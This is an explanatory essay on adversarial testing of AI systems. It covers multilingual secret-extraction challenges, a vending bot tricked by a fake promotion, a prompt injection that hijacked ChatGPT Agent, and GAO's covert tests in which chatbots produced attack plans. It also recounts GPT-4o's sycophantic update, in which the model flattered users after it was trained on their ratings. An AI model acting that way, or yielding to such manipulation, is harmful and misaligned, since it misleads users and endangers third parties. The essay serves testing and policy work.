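She doesn't know the agent's worst-case behaviour, or what it would do for the most persuasive customer. If nobody has uploaded a doctored receipt yet, she can't tell from six quiet months whether the agent would pay out on one.

She also doesn't know what harm the system's tools could do together. One tool might look up an order by its number, and another might email an order summary to any address the customer types. Each tool would pass a check on its own, but someone who guesses order numbers could use the two together to collect strangers' names and addresses.

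Most customers leave after a few messages, so she has little evidence about how the agent behaves in long conversations. It may refuse a refund in its first reply and grant it in its thirtieth, after the customer has pleaded illness, threatened to sue and quoted the agent's apologies back to it. Similarly, if almost everyone writes in English, a few dozen polite questions in Polish won't show whether the safeguards work in Polish.

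An owner who never tests the system doesn't know whether its fallback works. When the shop staged a rush of 300 cases, the web form that should have relieved the clerks never appeared. Without that test, the owner would have discovered this during a real rush, with customers waiting. She also wouldn't know how fast her staff would notice a failure, because she would never have timed their response.

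The owner therefore has no estimate of the residual risk. She has decided she can accept 20 bad refunds a month, and she may know of three, but those are only the ones somebody noticed, and they don't include what a fraudster could do next month. A fixed limit in the refund tool would at least cap her losses without any testing. No such limit applies to customers' addresses, so she has no figure for them to compare with her tolerance.

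### Untested does not mean unsafe

Suppose that half of all shops with agents like this one have a serious flaw, and that a round of adversarial testing finds the flaw 80% of the time. If 100 shops run the test, 50 have a flaw and the testers find 40 of them. The other 10 get a clean result, and so do the 50 shops with no flaw. That makes 60 clean results, of which 10 are wrong:

P(flaw, given a clean result) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.17.

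A clean test result lowers the chance of a serious flaw from 50% to about 17%. If the shop doesn't test, the chance stays at 50%, and neither a critic who calls the agent unsafe nor an owner who calls it safe has enough evidence for the claim.

Testing also lets the other 40 shops make repairs. If each repair works and no shop has more than one serious flaw, 10 shops in 100 will still have a flaw, compared with 50 without testing.

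The starting figure of 50% is a guess, and the benefit of testing depends on it. If a simpler product has a 5% chance of a serious flaw, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1%. Some owners could reasonably skip the test and accept the 5% risk.

The 80% figure matters just as much, and it holds only for the kinds of flaw that testers look for. Suppose half of all serious flaws appear only in long conversations, but the testers send only single messages. They will find 80% of the other half, or 40% overall, and a clean result will lower the chance of a flaw only to about 38%.

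Many testers study only single messages. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of attacks on language models, and 19 of them worked this way. One of the other three had shown that a model may refuse a direct request for bomb-making instructions but provide them when the request is spread over several messages that hide its purpose.

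None of the 22 had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science, even though one of them said that judging instructions for poison gas requires a professional. Ten reused existing collections, often inheriting the original authors' definitions of harm. One had chosen mostly illegal requests because they seemed more important than fake news about celebrities. Another had used a collection that listed over 100 harmful actions and found that most were the same action in different words. A shop that tested its agent with such a collection might learn that the agent won't help with a robbery, but not how it handles refunds.

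The study provides less evidence about commercial testing, because fifteen of the interviewees were PhD students, only three came from industry, and the researchers excluded projects on security exploits. Professional testers who attack whole products may well cover more.

### The same app in another language

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) invited more than 80 testers from 14 countries to attack seven simulated apps. Each app held a secret phrase, and the testers had three hours to extract as many as they could, working in English and in a language of their own country. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

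| Type of attack | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the purpose of a request in its wording | 48% | 59% |
| Using odd spellings, codes or formats | 22% | 53% |
| Appealing to authority, manners or local custom | 38% | 26% |
| Disguising the request as a technical task or a change of rules | 46% | 47% |

Odd spellings and codes worked more than twice as often in the regional languages as in English, while appeals to authority and custom worked less often. The last type worked almost equally well in both. Even in English, two of the four types succeeded in nearly half of attempts.

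These rates don't measure how often real products leak. The apps ran on two fairly small open models, and some had weak defences by design. One app's instructions said security was not a concern. The testers also attempted the same seven tasks in both languages, so solving a task in one language may have helped them in the other.

One tester needed 58 attempts to extract the phrase from an app in English, but only one in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), an earlier summary, adds that the English attempts took more than an hour. One tester and one app can't establish how much weaker the safeguards are in Khmer. But a company that tested only in English would have seen the app resist for over an hour and would have had no reason to suspect a problem in Khmer.

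To fill this gap, the shop would need a native speaker who can improvise, because translating the English attacks wouldn't be enough. Singaporean testers found that formal Malay translated from English worked less well than everyday Malay. Vietnamese testers finished their easy tasks within 30 minutes by exploiting weaknesses in how the apps handled Vietnamese, but the same approach was much less successful on apps in other languages, such as Malay.

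It would also need that person to repeat each attack. One app gave a harmless reply when asked in Khmer, "Do you know things I don't know?" After the organisers changed only the secret phrase, the app answered the same question by revealing the phrase and telling the user not to tell anyone.

### What the substitutes can reveal

A company that doesn't attack its system usually has other evidence, such as benchmark scores, the supplier's tests, monitoring and complaints. In April 2025, OpenAI got good results for an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, from both its own fixed tests and a trial with users, but those results were misleading.

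The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that results from the company's fixed tests had generally looked good and that a small group of users had liked the new version. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly" off. But none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, so the testers had no score to support their unease, and OpenAI released the update.

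The users' approval was weak evidence. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards in the model's training, and it used the same kind of rating to judge the trial. A model rewarded in training for pleasing people will probably do well in a trial that measures whether people are pleased, even if it gives them bad advice.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. That was fairly quick, but 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

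Adversarial testing might also have missed the model's sycophancy. OpenAI reserved red teaming for its most advanced models and for risky new products, its safety tests mostly concerned malicious users, and nobody had made sycophancy a target. However, a tester told to get the model to approve a foolish decision would probably have noticed the problem within a few conversations.

Benchmarks are the easiest substitute for adversarial testing. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines, recommends public benchmarks that suit the organisation, because they save work and allow comparison with similar apps. The shop could use one to check whether its agent writes hateful text. But IMDA names no standard benchmark for data leaks, since leaks depend on which records an app can access. No public benchmark contains the shop's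 orders or covers its email tool, which will write to any address. IMDA recommends red teaming to find such blind spots and to probe further wherever a benchmark has revealed a weakness.

The supplier's tests can go deeper than any the shop could afford, and they are much more likely to find a dangerous flaw in the model itself. But *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, a report from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, notes that much current work on testing concerns the safety of models, not the reliability of the applications that companies build from them.

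Buyers often can't see the results of safety testing. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers public information on 30 widely used AI agents up to the end of 2025. For 25 of them, the developer had published no internal safety results, and for 23 the researchers found no information about testing by outsiders. Only four agents had a safety report that covered the agent itself as well as the underlying model. Developers had published capability scores for nine of the 30.

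The shop's refund agent is most like the business agents in the Index, which were the worst documented. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each product, and for business agents they couldn't find 66% of it. An outside security firm had tested one of these products, HubSpot's Breeze, by attacking it, but HubSpot hadn't published the method or the results.

Models have a similar publication gap. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a review of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. The reviewers could match a published safety result to only 31 of the models, and only nine of those had one available by launch.

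Many of these companies may have tested their systems in private, but for a buyer, an unpublished test has the same effect as no test. Staufer and colleagues marked missing items as "none found" and gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

Monitoring covers the whole deployed system as real customers use it, which neither benchmarks nor a supplier's tests can do. But it can't show what an untried attack would do, and it can miss a small fraud. Suppose the shop pays between 80 and 120 refunds on a normal day. Five false claims a day, at $80 each, could easily leave the total within that range and would cost $12,000 a month.

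The owner also can't be sure that her alarms work until something sets them off. She could test them by planting a few fake refunds and timing how long her staff take to notice. Some products might give her little to monitor and no way to intervene. Of the 30 agents in the Index, 12 either had no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached their limit. Four could act on their own but had no documented way to stop them.

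User reports can expose harms that nobody thought to test for, and feedback helped OpenAI see its mistake within days. But the people involved may have a reason to keep quiet, or may not know that anything went wrong. A fraudster who has collected $80 won't report it. A customer whose address the agent gave to a stranger may never find out, and one who relied on a false promise may take months to discover it was false. Complaints reveal wrongful refusals more reliably, because those customers know at once that they haven't got their money.

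### When less testing is reasonable

A florist whose chatbot only gives opening hours has little reason to pay for a round of attacks. A rough calculation shows why. If testing finds 80% of serious flaws, and a flaw would go on to cause a loss unless someone repaired it, then a test is worth about

0.8 × (chance of a serious flaw) × (loss it would cause).

A test is worth $8,000 to the furniture shop, which has a 50% chance of a flaw that would cost it $20,000. It is worth $40 to the florist, which has a 10% chance of a $500 loss. A $3,000 test is therefore worth buying only for the furniture shop.

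In its Starter Kit, IMDA similarly rejects a universal standard for all apps, because a medical diagnosis app has to be more accurate than one that answers general enquiries. NIST says its framework is not a checklist and lets organisations select the parts they use. In Govern 1.3, it also asks them to base the amount of risk management on their risk tolerance. So an owner who does less for a harmless product is following the framework, provided she has considered what the product could do.

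The size of a business is a poor guide to how much harm its AI system could do. A clinic with two doctors might run a chatbot that tells patients how much medicine to take, and one wrong answer could kill someone. What the business itself could lose is also a poor guide, because it leaves out losses to other people. If a shop's agent reveals a customer's address to a violent former partner, the shop's loss may be small. And when a thousand florists use the same chatbot, one trick might work against all of them, even though no single florist has enough at stake to look for it.

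Small businesses can often afford some testing, because the simplest attacks are cheap to try. In Singapore, one of the simulated apps ran a vending machine. A tester told it, in English, that a "Happy Friday" promotion had cut all prices by 90%, and it sold a soda for 10 cents. In Chinese, saying that the price had changed because of an emergency was enough. Two clerks at a small shop could invent twenty such stories in an afternoon and try each one ten times. They would miss the cleverer attacks, but they would learn how their system handles simple ones.

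They could also start from existing guidance. IMDA has since released a second Starter Kit, for agents, with a four-step approach, according to Telecompaper's *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce*. An owner with no time for any of this can remove the agent's refund tool and leave payments to the clerks. She still won't know how easily a customer could mislead the agent, but the agent could no longer pay anyone.

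### Writing down what nobody measured

In Measure 1.1, NIST asks organisations to start with the most significant risks and to document any that "will not – or cannot – be measured". The shop therefore shouldn't put off measuring the risk of stolen addresses just because timing the agent's replies is easier. The quoted phrase covers both risks that an organisation chooses not to measure and risks that it is unable to measure. For example, the shop may decide not to test its agent in Polish, and it can't test a model that the AI company hasn't released.

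The clause sets no format. Even after all its testing, the shop might have to include these entries for the refund agent:

| Unmeasured risk | Why the shop has no figure | What limits the harm for now |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reveals an address in a language other than English | Will not measure before March, when a Polish and a Spanish speaker can help | The agent can't open customer records in those conversations |
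| It gives in after more than 30 messages | Will not measure, because each test takes a clerk half an hour | A clerk takes over after 30 messages |
| A customer combines the order lookup with the email tool | Will not measure until the next round of attacks | The email tool writes only to the address on the order |
| The AI company's next model behaves differently | Cannot measure before the company releases it | The refund tool stays off until the saved attacks have run |
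| Someone invents a new kind of attack | Cannot measure | Refunds without a matching record stop at $2,000 a month; nothing limits false promises |

Each entry also needs a date for review and the name of someone responsible, or "will not measure before March" may turn into never.

Such a list might have helped OpenAI in 2025. Its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems, but the launch process included none of that work. When deciding whether to release the update, the company would have seen the good scores alongside an entry stating that no launch test measured sycophancy. It might then have given more weight to the testers who thought something was off.

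Even after writing a risk down, the shop should still demonstrate, under Measure 2.6, that its residual risk is within its tolerance. For refunds, it can do this without a failure rate because of the monthly ceiling. For false promises under a new kind of attack, it has neither a failure rate nor a limit. The owner could add a limit by having the agent quote the returns policy word for word and send every other question about returns to a clerk. If she decides that this would annoy too many customers, she should record in the entry that she accepted the risk without knowing its size.

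## Who should do the testing, and whether it should be required

The owner of the furniture shop chooses which attacks to run on her agent, what counts as a failure and which risks to leave unmeasured. AI companies make the same choices about their models, and their mistakes can hurt many more people. Some experts would leave the testing to the companies, while others want governments or independent testers to do it. They also disagree about whether the law should require testing.

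### What each tester brings

Developers know their systems best. They can read the internal logs, attack a model months before its release and fix the flaws they find. But a serious flaw may force them to delay a product, so their testers work for a company with an incentive not to find one.

Governments employ experts on weapons, spies and terrorists, and some of what they know is secret. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that Anthropic gave this as a reason for working with government testers. But a government may also want its own country's companies to succeed, and the next election can change who oversees the testers.

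Academics, nonprofits and security firms lose nothing if a product fails their tests. They have less access to the system than its developer does, unless the developer grants them more. An auditor who wants the developer to hire them again is also not fully independent.

Outside testers are most useful if they look in different places from the developer. Suppose a company's own testers find 80% of serious flaws and an outside team would find 60%. If the two teams miss flaws independently, only 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of the flaws escape both. But if the outsiders use the same methods and find only flaws the company already knew about, 20% still escape.

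Companies have several reasons not to let outsiders test their models. An unreleased model is a trade secret, and anyone who receives a version without safeguards could leak or misuse it. Deep testing also takes up company engineers' time. Criminals can use a published jailbreak until the company fixes the flaw, which may take months.

### A covert test by the US government

In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of the US Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling their developers. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in November, reports that each of the four produced a feasible plan for an attack in less than 12 hours.

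The investigators used two scenarios, one involving a bomb and the other meant to cause economic harm. They randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and tested each platform once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Safeguards triggered on all four platforms, which refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts. The investigators got past the safeguards with common techniques, then checked the resulting plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. GAO did not publish its prompts or link any result to a named platform, but it shared its findings with the companies that asked for them.

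FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that one company reviewed the more than 300 prompts with GAO. The company's staff said that a third of the prompts received harmless answers, a third were refused, and the rest drew responses that steered the user towards something less harmful. Kevin Walsh of GAO replied that the investigators had still got what they wanted.

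The company and GAO could both be right. The company's three categories, each about a third of the prompts, cover nearly all of them, so by its count hardly any single reply was harmful. But someone may be able to assemble a hundred harmless answers into a plan. A success rate per reply would have made this product look very safe. GAO judged the finished plan, which is closer to what an attacker cares about.

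All four companies told GAO that their products had improved since the test. They generally pointed to their existing policies and said that models make mistakes or that no technology can stop every misuse. Anthropic said it assumes any single protection can fail and therefore uses several layers. It also disputed the comparison between the models.

Anthropic has a point, since four single tests can't rank four products. Two platforms faced one scenario and two faced the other, and the published results don't identify any of them. The investigators' success in a single attempt is also weak evidence of how often a platform would fail, since they could have succeeded even if the true chance of success were only 5%.

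The four results together are stronger evidence. If the investigators had the same chance *p* of success on each platform, and the tests were independent, they would succeed on all four with probability *p*⁴, which is below 5% unless *p* is at least 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.47. So a team like GAO's, with up to 12 hours, probably had about an even chance or better of breaking a typical leading chatbot in spring 2026. Less practised users might do worse, and GAO acknowledges that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

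It is harder to say how much the chatbots would have helped a real attacker. GAO concedes that the information wasn't new, but says the chatbots turned it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. None of the four tests had anyone try the same task with a search engine, so they didn't measure how much time the chatbots saved.

GAO's secrecy was valuable because the companies couldn't prepare for the test or treat the investigators' accounts differently. It also meant GAO tested the whole product, including the systems that suspend accounts. But the investigators couldn't see why a safeguard had failed, and the developers couldn't start repairs until they heard about the failure.

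### A test by journalists and campaigners

A month before GAO's test, the broadcaster CNN and the Centre for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published a test of ten popular chatbots. They opened accounts as 13-year-olds in the United States and Ireland and tried 18 scenarios, including school shootings and political assassinations, which gave them 720 responses to score.

Eight of the ten chatbots helped users plan violence, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. Perplexity did so in every test and Meta AI in 97% of them. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused in more than half of cases, and Claude discouraged violence in 76% of its responses. Character.AI, where users chat with fictional characters, encouraged violence in seven cases.

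Because all the chatbots faced the same scenarios, this test supports comparisons that GAO's can't. The gap between Perplexity and Meta AI is about two responses in 72, which is too small to matter. The gap between those two and Claude is much too large to be due to chance, even if we treat the sample size as 18 scenarios rather than 72 responses. CCDH concluded that effective safeguards exist and that most companies choose not to use them. The results support the claim that companies could do better, but they don't show how often the stronger safeguards lead to wrongful refusals.

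Meta said it had taken steps to fix the problems, while Google and OpenAI pointed to newer models. Character.AI said it tells users on its site that all conversations are fictional.

CCDH had no stake in finding few failures, but an alarming result supported its call for politicians to regulate AI companies. That doesn't make its figures wrong, but readers need the scoring rule and the transcripts to check them, as they would if a company reported a failure rate of zero.

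### Testing with the company's help

Government testers can find more if the company gives them access to its systems. In 2025 OpenAI worked with CAISI, the US centre that helped analyse the attack competitions, and with its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes both projects in unusual detail.

CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and use a computer for its user, and attacked the product after its release in July. It found two new security flaws. At first the team thought nobody could exploit them because of other protections. Then it combined them with a prompt injection that hijacked the agent, and this attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled any computer the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites where they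 had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

The attack required expertise in both AI and ordinary computer security. A tester who knew only one field might have judged the flaws harmless.

UK AISI concentrated on safeguards against biological misuse and received much deeper access:

| What OpenAI provided | How it helps a tester |
|---|---|
| Prototypes of new safeguards | The tester can attack them before OpenAI relies on them |
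| Models with some safeguards removed | The tester can see what a successful attack would obtain |
| Internal rules on biological misuse | The tester knows what the safeguards should block |
| The written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations | The tester can see why an attack escaped notice |
| A way to switch off single safeguards and account bans | The tester can study one layer at a time and keep going after being caught |

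The work began in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked again. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI was looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any harmful request. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to product changes, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its rules, and some to further training of the filters. UK AISI also found settings that let harmful material in or out without any filter detecting it.

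By the end, UK AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many alarms. An ordinary user would probably have lost their account before finishing. UK AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger, though OpenAI is the source for this judgement.

Anthropic opened its systems to the same two institutes. They found a universal jailbreak so serious that the company rebuilt its safeguards instead of patching them, CyberScoop reports. Some of the other tricks were simple, such as claiming that a human had already reviewed the request.

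These projects are good evidence that outsiders find flaws a capable company has missed. They also got flaws repaired quickly, which GAO's covert test could not do. But the companies chose what to open to testing and when, and most of what the public knows about the results comes from the companies' announcements.

### Who tests in the United States now

Rozen and Godoy report in *What we know about US stress tests* that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in the US programme in 2026. Five companies have therefore agreed to work with the government's testers. Meta was not among them, although in 2023 it had promised to let independent experts check its models for biological and cyber risks.

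The programme has grown, but the centre that runs it has weakened. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has no permanent director, and its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics fear politicians could soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others think closeness to the president might bring it more money.

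A government test with unpublished results may still lead to repairs, but it can't help buyers choose between products. The White House has been secretive about its rules as well as its results. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in August 2026 it completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models. Five weeks later it had not released the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

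In late September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord had no deadlines at first, but the companies agreed to some in December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company should have an internal team that monitors model safety, a timetable for technical controls and an external auditor. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have convened an independent board committee to review its compliance.

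Auditors could become an important check, but so far the companies have promised only to hire them, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Because the companies also choose and presumably pay the auditors, much will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see and publish.

### How outsiders report a flaw

People find many flaws by accident or by testing systems without a company's invitation. Suppose a customer discovers that a shop's AI agent will email another customer's order details to any address. The fault might lie with the shop, the AI company or the firm that made the email tool, and she can't tell which. If the AI company's model is at fault, hundreds of other shops may have the same problem.

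In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws, run by AI developers, security organisations and databases of AI incidents. Only three let people report anonymously. Eight shared or coordinated reports with other organisations, and nine had a route to public disclosure. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know some of these channels existed.

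Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks often transfer between models, so reporting an attack to one company leaves the others exposed. A conscientious researcher might want to warn a dozen organisations, and filling in their forms could take a day or more.

The same researchers built a tool, also called FLARE-AI, to replace the dozen forms with one. They consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Those who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted detail. The tool therefore requires six answers and shows up to 30 questions depending on what the reporter has found. It produces a machine-readable report and suggests who should receive it. It doesn't accept images of child sexual abuse, which are illegal even to hold, and refers the reporter to the authorities instead.

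One recipient of FLARE-AI's reports is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has long coordinated repairs to ordinary software. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that the centre's experts review a report, contact the affected companies if necessary, and can give the flaw a number in the public catalogue that security staff consult. But Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) acknowledge in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that when FLARE-AI launched in July 2026, it was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

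A reporting channel also has to manage the danger that findings spread. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, the independent evaluator Transluce warns the developer in advance about security vulnerabilities, which include universal jailbreaks and other flaws that could soon help an attacker and have a feasible repair. It treats most problems with a model's behaviour separately because the case for secrecy is weaker. Flattery, for instance, harms users whether or not anyone publishes the finding, and publicity may push the company to act. Another way to limit the danger is GAO's approach of publishing the result without the instructions for reproducing it.

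### Protection for good-faith testers

Someone who tries to jailbreak a commercial chatbot is usually breaking the company's terms of use, so the company could close their account or, in principle, sue. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, argue that such risks lead many researchers to keep quiet about what they find or to tell only one company. They summarise a 34-author paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which proposes that developers promise not to punish people who test in good faith (a "safe harbour"). The paper provides legal wording that companies can copy. It also recommends paying people who report flaws and setting up a centre to pass reports to every affected company.

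Companies can fairly object that a criminal caught attacking a product could claim to be a researcher. A safe harbour therefore needs conditions that outsiders can check. The shop might promise not to take legal action against anyone who tests its agent from their own account, stops as soon as the agent reveals another customer's data, returns any refund and gives the shop 30 days to fix the flaw before publishing. A fraudster would fail at least one of these conditions because he wants to keep the money.

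Safe harbours cost companies little and don't require them to reveal secrets. But they only help people testing the public product, so they don't replace the access UK AISI had to safeguards in development.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains the most direct legal requirement for adversarial testing. Article 55 requires the makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold that leading models passed some time ago. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaching it since 2 August 2026. Article 55 doesn't require outside testers, but Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a model itself or appoint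 independent experts to do so.

The Code of Practice that accompanies the Act goes further. Companies can sign it to show how they comply, but it is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign in 2025. Signatories agree that qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, will test a model. They may skip the independent testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search properly and can't find anyone qualified. They also promise not to retaliate against outside evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not misusing customers' data. This promise is much like the safe harbour that researchers asked for.

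Article 15 concerns high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. These systems must resist errors and faults, and the Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. They must also withstand attempts to manipulate them, including inputs designed to cause mistakes. Article 15 therefore covers both halves of NIST's clause on safety and safe failure, but as a legal duty. It sets a standard for the result but does not name red teaming as the way to meet it, and for most high-risk uses the maker may assess its own compliance. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, moves the date Article 15 applies from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

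California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, relies on disclosure. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new model of this kind, it must also publish a summary of those assessments and state the extent to which outsiders took part. A developer that involved no outsiders could comply by saying so. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have required yearly outside audits.

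International pledges commit signatories to less. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate", as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). A signatory could therefore skip outside testing and say that it wasn't appropriate.

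| Rule | Whom it covers | Outside testing | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Makers of the most powerful general models | Not required, but the Commission may order its own | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign | Expected, with exceptions | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Makers of high-risk systems | Not for most uses | From December 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | The largest developers | Companies must disclose how far outsiders took part | Yes |
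| White House accord | Six companies | Each hires an external auditor | No |
| Paris Call | Ten companies and six countries | "Where appropriate" | No |

The furniture shop falls outside all of these rules. It didn't train the model, and a refund agent isn't on the EU's list of high-risk uses. The AI company may be legally required to test the model by attacking it, but none of the rules requires anyone to do the same to the agent the shop built from it.

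### Whether to make it compulsory

People who want a legal requirement argue that a company that delays a release by a month for outside testing may lose customers to one that doesn't, and that a rule for everyone would remove that disadvantage. Voluntary access also lasts only as long as both sides want it. CAISSI's silence since the summer shows how quickly outsiders can stop getting information about a programme when no law requires anyone to report on it.

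Opponents worry that a legally required test would turn into a checklist. Unlike the wall in a car crash test, attackers change their methods, so a required set of attacks on an AI system would soon be out of date, and companies could train their models to pass it. Qualified testers are also scarce, and the Code of Practice makes an exception for companies that can't find any.

Cost is a good argument against one rule for everybody. If an outside test costs $200,000, a company with 50 million users would pay less than half a cent per user, while a shop with sales of $3 million a year would pay almost 7% of its annual sales, perhaps more than its whole profit. The EU and California both spare small businesses this cost by limiting their strictest duties to powerful models, which they identify largely by the computing used in training. But training compute is a poor measure of harm in use,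 because even a small model can run a clinic's chatbot that gives the wrong dose.

The evidence for outside testing is stronger than the evidence for requiring it. CAISI and UK AISI found serious flaws in products that OpenAI had already tested, and GAO got past the safeguards of four leading companies. But the cooperative projects were voluntary, and it isn't clear that a company acting under legal orders would have switched off its account bans for the testers or met them every week. The EU has had the power to fine companies under Article 55 for only four months, which is too short to tell whether compulsion works better.

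A modest legal duty could help to settle whether outside testing should be required. Companies would record who first found each serious flaw (their own staff, a government, a hired auditor, an independent researcher or a criminal) and how long it took to fix, then give regulators the totals. If outsiders kept finding flaws that the company's own testers had missed, lawmakers would have a strong reason to require outside testing. If outsiders rarely did, the money might be better spent on the company's own testers.
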